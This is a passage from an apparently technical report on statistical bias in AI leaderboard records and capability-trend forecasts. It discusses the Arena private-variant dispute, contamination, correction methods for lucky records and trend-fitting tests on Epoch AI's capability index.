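The Llama 4 dispute involved the same kind of selection on a larger scale. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Companies could see the private ratings and did not have to publish them, so they could test many variants and release the one with the highest rating.

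The size of the advantage depends on how much the variants' ratings differ. Singh and colleagues simulated the strategy, but their paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 rating points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Under the normal formula, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and was not evidence about real ratings. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points.

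Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the two uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse. The ranges were about ±21 points. If they are 95% ranges and votes are independent, the better of two identical copies would be rated about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. More votes for each variant would reduce both figures.

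Two different versions of a larger Aya model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. If so, releasing the better version is an improvement, at least for Arena's voters, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good use of the site. The rating is misleading to the extent that choosing the higher-scoring version rewarded luck, or if the public gets a different model from the one tested. The second problem happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference.

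Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena has, since 18 September 2025, labelled its rating "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires the developer of a model that appears on the site shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the public version differs.

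The policy still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

Votes cast after a variant is chosen reduce the bias, because they played no part in the choice. They reduce it more slowly if the rating still counts the old votes. If a rating combines 3,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 new ones, about three-fifths of the excess due to luck remains. Using only the new votes would remove it. Arena can exclude older votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July, though the changelog gives no reason for the change. A running maximum built on Arena ratings should leave out preliminary ones.

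Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried on other benchmarks. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many undisclosed variants a developer could have tried before a published lead lost its statistical support. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies give a developer few extra chances at a lucky score. In the paper's examples, trying 27 related variants raises the lead needed for statistical support by the same amount as trying 5 to 19 independent ones.

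The correlation between models' errors has to be measured on the score used to rank them. In a family of five related Qwen models, it was 0.90 over the pooled questions but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark, GSM8K, had 8.6% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the noise in the average, and the models' errors were less alike on it. For equally able variants, using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would shrink the estimated excess by more than half. The 0.46 figure also depends on the resampling method, and it rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark, MMLU, instead of single questions.

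Many published leads are too small to show that the higher model is better, even if no variants were hidden. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead lacked statistical support even without any allowance for private testing. One of the other three leads lost its support when the analysis allowed for as few as three hidden variants.

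### Contamination and training for the test

Leaked test material also raises scores, but not through luck. If a model passes 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks only because it has memorised the answers, its score is five points too high. Each bootstrap draw contains about the same share of leaked tasks, so the model keeps its advantage in nearly every draw, and the calculation counts that advantage as ability.

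The leak can even make the bootstrap's correction smaller. With two equally able models, the expected excess from luck is about 1.0 points. If a leak raises one model's score by five points, the excess from luck falls to about 0.2, because that model now wins nearly every time. The bootstrap would therefore show a clear winner with little inflation, although the winner's score is five points too high.

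Training for a particular test also inflates scores, even without leaked answers. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of that data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but a forecaster should still expect training for a test to raise scores on that kind of test much more than elsewhere.

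New tasks from the same source would expose memorised answers but not training for the test, because a model trained that way would do well on the new tasks too. To detect such training, a forecaster has to compare the record-holder's lead on that benchmark with its lead on different tests of the same skill.

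## Correcting a running series for lucky records

A running maximum leaves out a strong model's score if bad luck pushes it below the current record. But when good luck inflates a score enough to set a record, the error stays in the series until another model beats that score. On a single leaderboard, the winner's curse comes from choosing the highest score once. A running series repeats that choice at every release, with the previous winner still among the candidates.

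### A series with no real progress

Suppose developers release a series of models that all have a true ability of 150 ECI points. Each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.85 points. This gives a 90% interval 6.1 points wide, about as wide as those at the top of the September 2026 table. The running maximum of the scores rises even though the true frontier is flat.

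| Models released | Average apparent rise | Average number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The rise is σ times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. The *n*th model has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest so far, so the average number of records is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

More than half of the rise over 13 models comes in the first four releases, so a reader could easily mistake the curve for fast progress followed by a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, 3.1 points gained through luck alone would look like a 50% longer time horizon.

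Lucky records also last longer as the series goes on. For any *n*, the record-holder after *n* releases has a 50% chance of still holding the record after 2*n* releases.

### How real progress limits the error

Now let each release be better than the previous one by a fixed amount. An old lucky score then has to compete with models that are truly stronger, and it soon loses. With the same noise, the running maximum settles at a constant average distance above the true frontier:

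| True gain per release | Average excess in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit |
| 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.85 points | 0.4 points |
| 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

The records in the September table rise by 2.2 points on average, which would put the excess at about a third of a point. That estimate is probably too low for the real series, because the average gain is calculated from records that were selected partly by luck, and because several developers often release models of similar strength within a few weeks.

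If the true frontier rises 14 points a year, it takes 78 days to catch up with a record that is 3 points too high. The median record in the September table lasted 52 days before another model beat it. Errors could last much longer in earlier years. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's interval in the September table is more than 9 points wide, so a lucky score could have distorted the series for that whole year.

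### Level and slope

A constant excess raises the whole series without changing its slope, so the forecast crossing date is too early by the excess divided by the yearly growth. At 14 points a year, an excess of half a point makes the date 13 days too early, and an excess of 1.9 points makes it about 50 days too early.

The slope becomes too steep if the excess grows. Suppose two equally able models compete for the record at the start of a 21-month period and eight at the end. The average excess then grows from 1.0 to 2.6 points, which adds about 0.9 points a year to the measured growth. If competitors drop out or measurements improve, the slope becomes too shallow.

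Growing noise has the same effect as growing competition, and it is a particular risk at the newest end of a series, where models have few test results. At the oldest end, a series that begins with a single model has no excess on average, so the build-up of excess over the next few releases looks like capability growth. Loading all earlier eligible models before the start date, as the sample entry rules require, largely avoids this.

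The intervals in the September table widen from 2.8 points for o1 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, but some of that widening probably comes from the scale itself. The length of an ECI unit is uncertain, which adds uncertainty to the score of any model far above the two fixed points. This error moves the scores of all the strongest models together, so it can make the slope too steep or too shallow, but it doesn't help one of them outscore another.

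### Four models near the top

The top four models in the September table have almost the same interval. The last column gives each one's chance of being the most capable of the four, assuming their errors are independent and roughly normal.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 24% |
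| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.59 | 158.91–164.69 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.06 | 158.72–164.44 | 13% |

Fable 5 is more likely than not to be weaker than one of the other three. Against GPT-5.5 Pro alone, its chance of being the stronger model is

Φ(d / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)),

where *d* is the lead, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, ρ is their correlation, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Dividing the width of each 90% interval by 3.29 gives standard deviations of 1.95 and 1.80. With independent errors, the lead of 0.77 points gives a probability of 0.61. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 0.66, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 0.82.

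Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro took many of the same benchmarks, so some of their errors are shared. If the index overestimates the difficulty of a test on which both did well, both scores are too high, and the error largely cancels when they are compared. But Claude models tend to be relatively strong in software and OpenAI's in mathematics, so adding more software tests would raise Fable 5's score and lower GPT-5.5 Pro's. Uncertainty about the right mix of tests therefore pushes their errors in opposite directions.

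Two pieces of evidence suggest that the shared part is large. First, an earlier table from Epoch AI gives GPT-5 an interval of 147.33–156.34, although the index fixes its score at 150. Most of the recent models in that table also have intervals that extend about twice as far above the score as below it. Movement of the whole scale between bootstrap draws could explain both patterns. Second, the four scores above have a standard deviation of 0.59 points, and four equally able models with independent noise of 1.85 would be that close only about 4% of the time. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison picks out models that happen to have similar scores.

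The earlier table also puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Fable 5, by 161.29 to 161.00. In that table, Fable 5 never sets a record, and OpenAI keeps the lead it took with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. The change of leader affects the count of records by company, but the running maximum differs by only 1.2 points between the two tables, or about a month of progress. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166 in Lee's comparison, so the order of the four no longer affects the current level.

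### Requiring a margin

The simplest way to reject doubtful records is to count a new one only if it beats the old one by a set amount. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, developed this idea for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and use the published scores to improve the next one. Their algorithm works as follows, restated for scores where higher is better:

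1. Choose a step η, and publish the first entry's score.
2. When a new entry arrives, compute its score on the test data.
3. If the score exceeds the last published one by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the old score again and reveal nothing about the new one.

With scores between 0 and 1, the published number can rise only about 1/η times. Teams therefore learn little about the hidden answers, however many entries they submit. Blum and Hardt prove that after *t* entries on *n* test examples, the probability that the published score differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most

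exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen step, the largest error over *k* entries is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if teams choose each entry in response to all the earlier published scores. No method can do better than the order of √(log(k)/n).

The guarantee is far too loose to be useful for most AI benchmarks. With 500 tasks and 13 entries, even the best choice of η rules out only errors larger than about 37 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that teams see only what the algorithm publishes, but AI developers can run public benchmarks privately as often as they like. Multiple accounts cause a similar problem in competitions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

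For practical use, Blum and Hardt recommend a version that needs no fixed step. It compares the new entry task by task with the current best and requires a lead of more than s/√n, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. This corresponds to a significance test at roughly the 15% level, which they describe as mainly a heuristic. On 1,785 entries from a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. It also resisted an attack that made a worthless entry look good on the ordinary leaderboard by combining random guesses according to their published scores.

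ECI has no task-by-task results to compare, but a forecaster can require each new record to beat the previous one by a minimum number of points. If a single score has a standard deviation of 1.85 points, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 1.85 × √2, or 2.6 points. With a margin of 2.6 points, seven of the thirteen records remain: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro. A margin of one point removes only o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

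The 2.6-point margin delays the series. The raw series passes 155 points on 11 December 2025 and 158 on 5 March 2026, and the series with the margin passes them 56 and 49 days later. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to pass 158, missed the margin by less than 0.3 points. Several real but modest improvements in a row can therefore go unrecognised until they add up to the margin.

A margin also removes only part of the bias. In the example with no progress, it reduces the average apparent rise after 13 models from 3.1 to about 2.3 points. It filters out small lucky gains, but a model needs even more luck to pass the higher bar, and its full inflated score then enters the series. A margin is therefore better for deciding which company gets credit for a record than for estimating the level of the frontier. It is a poor rule for a safety alarm, where recognising a real jump two months late may do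 far more harm than a false alert.

### Redrawing the scores

Another approach is to draw a new score for every model from its interval, take the maximum, and repeat this thousands of times. The results show how uncertain the top score is, but their average is not a corrected estimate. For the four models above, assuming independent errors, the average maximum is 163.7, 1.2 points above the published record of 162.48. The 90% range runs from 161.6 to 166.0, and 82% of the maximums exceed the published record.

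The draws add random error to scores that already contain it. Fable 5's published score may be high because of a lucky error. Each draw then adds a new error to all four models' scores, and the maximum again favors the lucky ones. Plotting the average or median of these maxima as the "central estimate" therefore makes the bias worse.

The same draws can be used to estimate the bias, much as Xu and colleagues do with redrawn tasks. For each draw, the forecaster takes the model that ranks first and subtracts its published score from its drawn score. The average of these gaps is the estimated bias, which the forecaster subtracts from the published maximum. The forecaster must repeat this for every date on which an eligible model came out, whether or not it set a record. Drawing a smaller sample of tasks isn't possible when only benchmark averages are available. For the four models, the estimated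 bias is 1.8 points if the errors are independent, which gives a corrected level of 160.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias is only about 0.4 points. The published intervals don't give the correlation, so it is better to rerun Epoch AI's public code and keep each complete draw, which preserves the correlation between scores.

The lower figure, 160.7, is below the published scores of all four models, which is a warning sign. The method subtracts the average luck expected in such a contest, but the closeness of these four scores suggests that luck separated them by less than average.

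Unlike a running maximum, the corrected series can fall. In June, when only GPT-5.5 Pro was close to Fable 5, the estimated bias was 1.0 point, assuming independent errors, and the corrected level was 161.5. By late July the corrected level had dropped to 160.7, although no model had become weaker, because the arrival of two more close rivals had increased the estimated bias. The forecaster can publish such falls as revisions or prevent them by keeping the highest corrected value so far, but the second option brings back some of the bias.

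### Pulling scores towards a trend

In a running series, the forecaster can apply the shrinkage formula with the trend line in place of the field's average:

corrected score = T + w(X − T), with w = v² / (v² + σ²).

Here *X* is the published score, *T* is the trend's value on the release date, and *v* is now the standard deviation of true abilities around the trend.

The thirteen records scatter around Epoch AI's fitted line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The assumed noise of 1.85 points would more than account for this scatter, so the correction would put every score exactly on the line. If most of the noise is shared across models and only 0.6 points are specific to each one, *w* is about 0.73. GPT-5.5 Pro's score then falls from 161.71 to 161.3, and Fable 5's from 162.48 to 162.3. Fable 5's lead grows slightly because it was released seven weeks later, and the trend predicts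 higher scores for later models.

The correction relies heavily on the trend line. A model that was truly 4 points above the line would appear only 2.9 points above it, so the correction hides part of the kind of jump a forecaster most needs to see. The line is also fitted to the same lucky records, so if they are all one point too high, the line is too, and shrinkage doesn't remove that error. Fitting a new trend to the shrunken scores would be circular and would make the forecast look more certain than it is.

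### Modelling true abilities together

A more complete method estimates the true abilities of all the models before taking the maximum. The forecaster specifies how noisy the tests are and how abilities are likely to vary, for example by developer, release date and model size. The fitted statistical model then produces many sets of plausible true abilities. Taking the highest ability in each set gives a range for the frontier. This range is free of selection bias if the assumptions are right.

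The procedure resembles redrawing the published scores, but it centres the draws differently. If Fable 5 scores 162.5 and three other AI models score 161.7, 161.6 and 161.1, all with noise of 1.85, a statistical model that allows them to have a common level would put all four near their average, 161.7, while redrawing would keep Fable 5 centred on its possibly lucky 162.5.

Epoch AI's new Bayesian version does not correct for lucky records by itself. It starts from wide ranges for every model's capability, so it pulls extreme scores back only slightly. Taking the maximum in each of its draws would probably add bias much as redrawing the scores does. A forecaster would have to add the assumption that models released at about the same time tend to have similar abilities.

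That assumption is the method's main drawback. If a model is far stronger than everything before it, the method will attribute part of its lead to luck, particularly if the model has few results. Allowing for occasional large jumps reduces this problem but also leaves more luck in the series. The method takes more work than the others, and outsiders may find its assumptions hard to check.

For the four leading models, treated as having independent errors, the methods give these levels:

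| Method | Estimated level |
|---|---|
| Published running maximum | 162.5 |
| Margin of 2.6 points | 161.7 |
| Average maximum over redrawn scores | 163.7 |
| Published maximum minus estimated bias | 160.7 |
| Full shrinkage to the trend on 9 June | 161.9 |
| Joint model with one common level | 161.7 |

The values other than the redrawn maximum, which shouldn't serve as an estimate, differ by at most 1.8 points, or about a month and a half of progress at the recent rate. For most threshold forecasts, this error is modest compared with the uncertainty about where the threshold lies. The joint model is the best choice for someone who can rerun the index. Anyone with only the published table would do better to keep the raw series and state a range for the bias than to subtract a precise-looking number.

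### Publishing the probability of a record

A list of records doesn't distinguish a lead of 0.3 points from one of 6 points. Publishing each model's record probability, the chance that it was truly more capable than every eligible model released before it, is more informative. With complete draws from a joint statistical model, this probability is the share of draws in which the AI model's ability exceeds that of every earlier eligible model.

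A rougher version compares each record only with the one before it. With independent errors and the published intervals, some of the results are:

| Model | Lead over previous record | Chance that the lead is real |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.03 | over 99% |
| o3-pro | 0.45 | 59% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.29 | 61% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.15 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | 61% |

Across all twelve changes of record-holder, the probabilities that the improvement is real add up to 9.8. About two of the twelve are therefore probably not real, though the table can't show which two. The true number may be higher, because the calculations use the published leads without correcting for the luck that helped models become record-holders. Comparing each model with every earlier one, not just the last record-holder, would also lower the probabilities a little.

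A model that never set a record can also have a substantial probability of being the best. Claude Opus 5 had about a one-in-five chance of being the best of the four leading models, but a normal record list omits it. Reporting such models restores some of the information that a running maximum discards.

Record probabilities cause no delay, since a new model can be listed immediately with a 55% probability of holding the record, and that figure can be revised as results come in. But they don't correct the level of the series. They are also harder to use in a simple rule, because a company or regulator that wants to act on a new record still has to choose the probability at which it will act. For a dangerous capability, it may be reasonable to act well below 50%.

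## Fitting a trend to the records and testing it

To predict when scores will cross a threshold, a forecaster has to extend a line or curve beyond the latest release. The usual tool is ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its formulas for uncertainty assume that the points scatter independently around the line and were not selected for being high, but the records in a running maximum violate both assumptions.

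### Why records break the rules of regression

A model joins the list only by beating the previous record, so each record sets a minimum for the next. In the September 2026 table, o1 scored 142.67 on 17 December 2024, about 1.6 points above the trend that Epoch AI later fitted. The trend did not reach that score until 28 January 2025. A model released during those six weeks with a score exactly on the trend would not have joined the list. Because this rule excludes only low scores, it also lets luck inflate the records.

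The thirteen records are also unevenly spaced, with gaps ranging from 16 to 104 days. A line fitted to the records gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led for 16 days, the same weight as o1, which led for 104.

Recording the maximum for every day fixes the weighting but turns 13 scores into 636 between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. The 104 daily copies of o1's score, for example, contain no more evidence about o1 than one copy does. A regression program that treats all 636 values as separate observations will therefore report a standard error about seven times too small (√(636/13) ≈ 7).

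### Four ways to prepare the data

For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers prepared each capability series in four ways:

1. Records only: one point for each model that beat all earlier releases.
2. Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants, whether or not they set a record.
3. Daily maximum: the best score so far, carried forward to every day until a new record replaces it.
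4. Daily interpolation: the same daily series, but with a straight line between one record and the next instead of a flat step.

Interpolating between records keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But it fills each gap using the later record's score, which nobody knew at the time. In a test of past forecasts, the interpolation therefore has to stop at the last record available on the forecast date.

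The named-release series is less affected by selection because it keeps models that fell short of the record, so it is a useful check on a pooled series. But it would be a poor replacement for one, because it covers only three developers and depends on which products each company treats as its main line.

A line through the records estimates how well a new record-holder would score if it came out on a given day, while a line through the daily maximum estimates the score of the best model already available. The best available model usually scores lower than the records line, because the maximum stays flat between records while the line keeps rising. In the September table, the daily-maximum line is about 1.1 points below the records line at the middle of the period.

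Once the records line reaches a threshold, the forecaster still has to wait for a developer to release a model. With the gaps in the September table, the average wait from a randomly chosen day to the next record is 32 days. A crossing date read off the records line is therefore about a month too early, before allowing for records that land above or below the line.

### The time since the last record

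By 13 August 2026, the release date of the newest models in the September table, no model had set a record for 65 days. Epoch AI's trend had risen to 164.48, while the running maximum was still 162.48. Those 65 days did not affect the fit, because its last data point was Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The line would have been the same if no models had been released in that time, or if a hundred had been released without setting a record.

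In fact they brought 20 models. The two strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.06 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.59, each scored about 2 points below the trend on its release date. Both scores are evidence that progress was running behind the trend, but a records-only fit discards them.

The 65-day wait was weak evidence of a slowdown by itself. Two of the twelve earlier gaps were longer, at 96 and 104 days. If records arrived at random, at the average rate of one every 53 days, about 29% of gaps would last longer than 65 days.

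A fit to the daily maximum includes the flat stretch, but its slope changes slowly. A straight line through the daily values rises 14.7 points a year with data up to 9 June, and 14.6 with the 65 flat days added. If no new record had been set by the end of the year, that slope would have dropped to about 13.0. The records-only slope would have stayed at 14.2, and its trend would have reached 169.9, more than 7 points above the maximum. The simplest safeguard is to print the number of days since the last record, and the gap between the trend and the current maximum, next to every forecast.

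### Eight curves and a test on later data

In the April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. Here *y* is capability, *t* is years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | can jump and change with reasoning models |
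| Piecewise linear | one line, or a line with a single break | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises, at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at a finite date |

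The constraints on the last five curves prevent them from slowing down, so only the two kinds of broken line can show a slowdown. The comparison therefore separates steady progress from acceleration well, but it provides little evidence about whether progress is about to level off.

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. In an expanding-window test, the researchers fitted a curve to the data up to a cut-off date, measured its errors on later data, moved the cut-off forward by one observation, and repeated the process. Before running the comparison, they chose the error over the six months after the cut-off as the main measure. They also recorded errors for the next observation and over three, nine and twelve months.

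One step of the test, using the September 2026 table, fits a line to the first six records, from o1-mini to GPT-5, and uses it to predict the four records set in the next six months. The line rises 14.0 points a year.

| Record | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 152.6 | 150.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.2 | 153.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 157.3 | 156.2 | −1.1 |

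The root-mean-square error is 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress. This slightly understates the method's error, because the calculation uses scores that Epoch AI revised after August 2025.

Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split did best on all three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then progress two to three times as fast as before. The conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

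WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on this setting, which could plausibly explain the lack of acceleration. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test had little power to detect a break.

The winning curve also relied on hindsight, because researchers knew by 2026 that reasoning models had changed the trend and built that knowledge into the formula. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have included a reasoning split among the candidates, so the curve's good score doesn't show that a similar forecast would have succeeded then. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that companies began making within the same few months: more computing per answer, more reinforcement learning, and visible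 or hidden reasoning text. The data can't separate their effects.

Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI compared the curves again after removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily series. It counted a curve as a near-tie if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test, and concludes that a precise growth rate can't be determined from the data. The acceleration may also not apply to all capabilities, because the three measures that show it lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training is easier.

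### The September 2026 trend and its interval

The September analysis keeps separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models and fits each line to records only. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models gain 14 points a year, based on 13 records, and non-reasoning models gain 6, based on 10. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The 4.7-point jump equals almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

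All models up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 count as non-reasoning and all later ones as reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A few later models may be misclassified, but a weak misclassified model can't set a record, so it doesn't affect the trend line.

Around each line Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval for the next record. It builds the interval as follows:

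1. Take 500 bootstrap versions of the index, each with slightly different scores for every model.
2. In each version, fit the line through the records again. This gives an intercept a, a slope b and a typical scatter s around the line.
3. Around each of the 500 lines, place a bell-shaped distribution with that scatter. Epoch AI uses Student's *t*, which has thicker tails than the normal curve and so allows for the small number of records.
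4. Average the 500 distributions, and read off the 5th and 95th percentiles for each date.

In symbols, the probability that a record on date *t* scores at most *y* is

F(y | t) = (1/500) × Σ_d F_ν((y − a_d − b_d t) / s_d),

where *d* numbers the bootstrap versions and F_ν is the distribution function of Student's *t* with ν degrees of freedom, which can also differ between versions.

The trend value for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. An ordinary regression on the thirteen published scores gives the same value but a narrower interval, from 165.5 to 170.5. Redrawing the index nearly doubles the width of the interval, and most of the increase is at the top, probably because of uncertainty about the size of an ECI unit.

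The interval still omits some sources of uncertainty. The standard formula for predicting a new point also accounts for fitting the line to a small sample, which multiplies the scatter by 1.22 for a prediction five months after the last of 13 records. Epoch AI's formula has no such factor, and redrawing the scores only partly makes up for this, because every redraw contains the same releases on the same dates. The interval also doesn't account for a change of trend, which is the most serious risk over a year or more.

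A forecaster can also get a rough range of dates from the same band by finding when its central line and edges reach a given score. The central line reaches 170 points on about 2 January 2027. The upper edge reaches it in mid-August 2026, and the lower edge, continued past the end of Epoch AI's table, in about mid-April 2027. This eight-month range is wide for a threshold that looks only 7.5 points away, and it doesn't include the wait for a release.

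### One break or two lines

Epoch AI's earlier acceleration analysis used data up to December 2025 and fitted a different shape, two lines that must meet at a single break. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The first version of the analysis fitted the second line less well, and correcting this moved the break by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1.

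Epoch AI compared this fit with a single straight line using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that fall with a closer fit and rise with extra parameters, so lower is better. The fit with the break scored lower on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. When the researchers resampled the 17 record points 2,000 times, it had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. This is moderately strong evidence of a change, but the researchers did not try a smooth exponential curve, which might have fit as well.

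The size and date of the change are less certain than the change itself.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The whole interval for the break falls before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, but this doesn't rule them out as the cause. The method can't represent a sudden jump because its two lines have to meet. If capability jumped in September, the best available fit would start the steeper line several months early. The analysis also appears to have given Gemini 1.5 Pro its score four months too soon, which moves the estimated break earlier. Two separate lines fit the history better, so the later estimate of 14 points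 a year is the better starting point for a forecast.

### How earlier forecasts and alarms did

Ho and colleagues tested a straight-line forecast as if it were September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's records, all of which came from reasoning models. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, just as reasoning models arrived, so the test shows how the method performs at a turning point rather than on average.

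The size of such a miss depends heavily on where the series begins. In the September 2026 table, five models set records between March 2023 and August 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line through those five rises only 2.3 points a year and predicts 131 for 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 scored 150, so the line misses by a large margin of 19 points. The line is so flat because it starts with GPT-4's high score, which later models took a long time to beat, and a single point has a large effect on a line fitted to only five.

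Ho and colleagues also tried to build a detector for accelerations. It fits two joined lines to the frontier models, estimates the break date, and flags an acceleration if the second slope is more than a set multiple of the first, such as twice. On artificial data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when progress accelerated for every developer's models than when it accelerated for only a quarter of models.

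The detector's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the detector never missed one, it would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones in 100 periods, so only 40% of its alarms would be right.

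On the real data, the detector found a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so it would have missed the acceleration that Epoch AI later treated as well established. Because it can raise so many false alarms and still miss the one known case, the detector is useful only for prompting a closer look. Ho and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly as they arrive.

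### Several curves fit the same past

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's task results, challenges any forecast that relies on a single curve. It fits four shapes to the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. On METR's scale, a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, about every 4.3 months here. All four fitted the data about equally well, and their forecasts diverged:

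| Shape | One-month time horizon | 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

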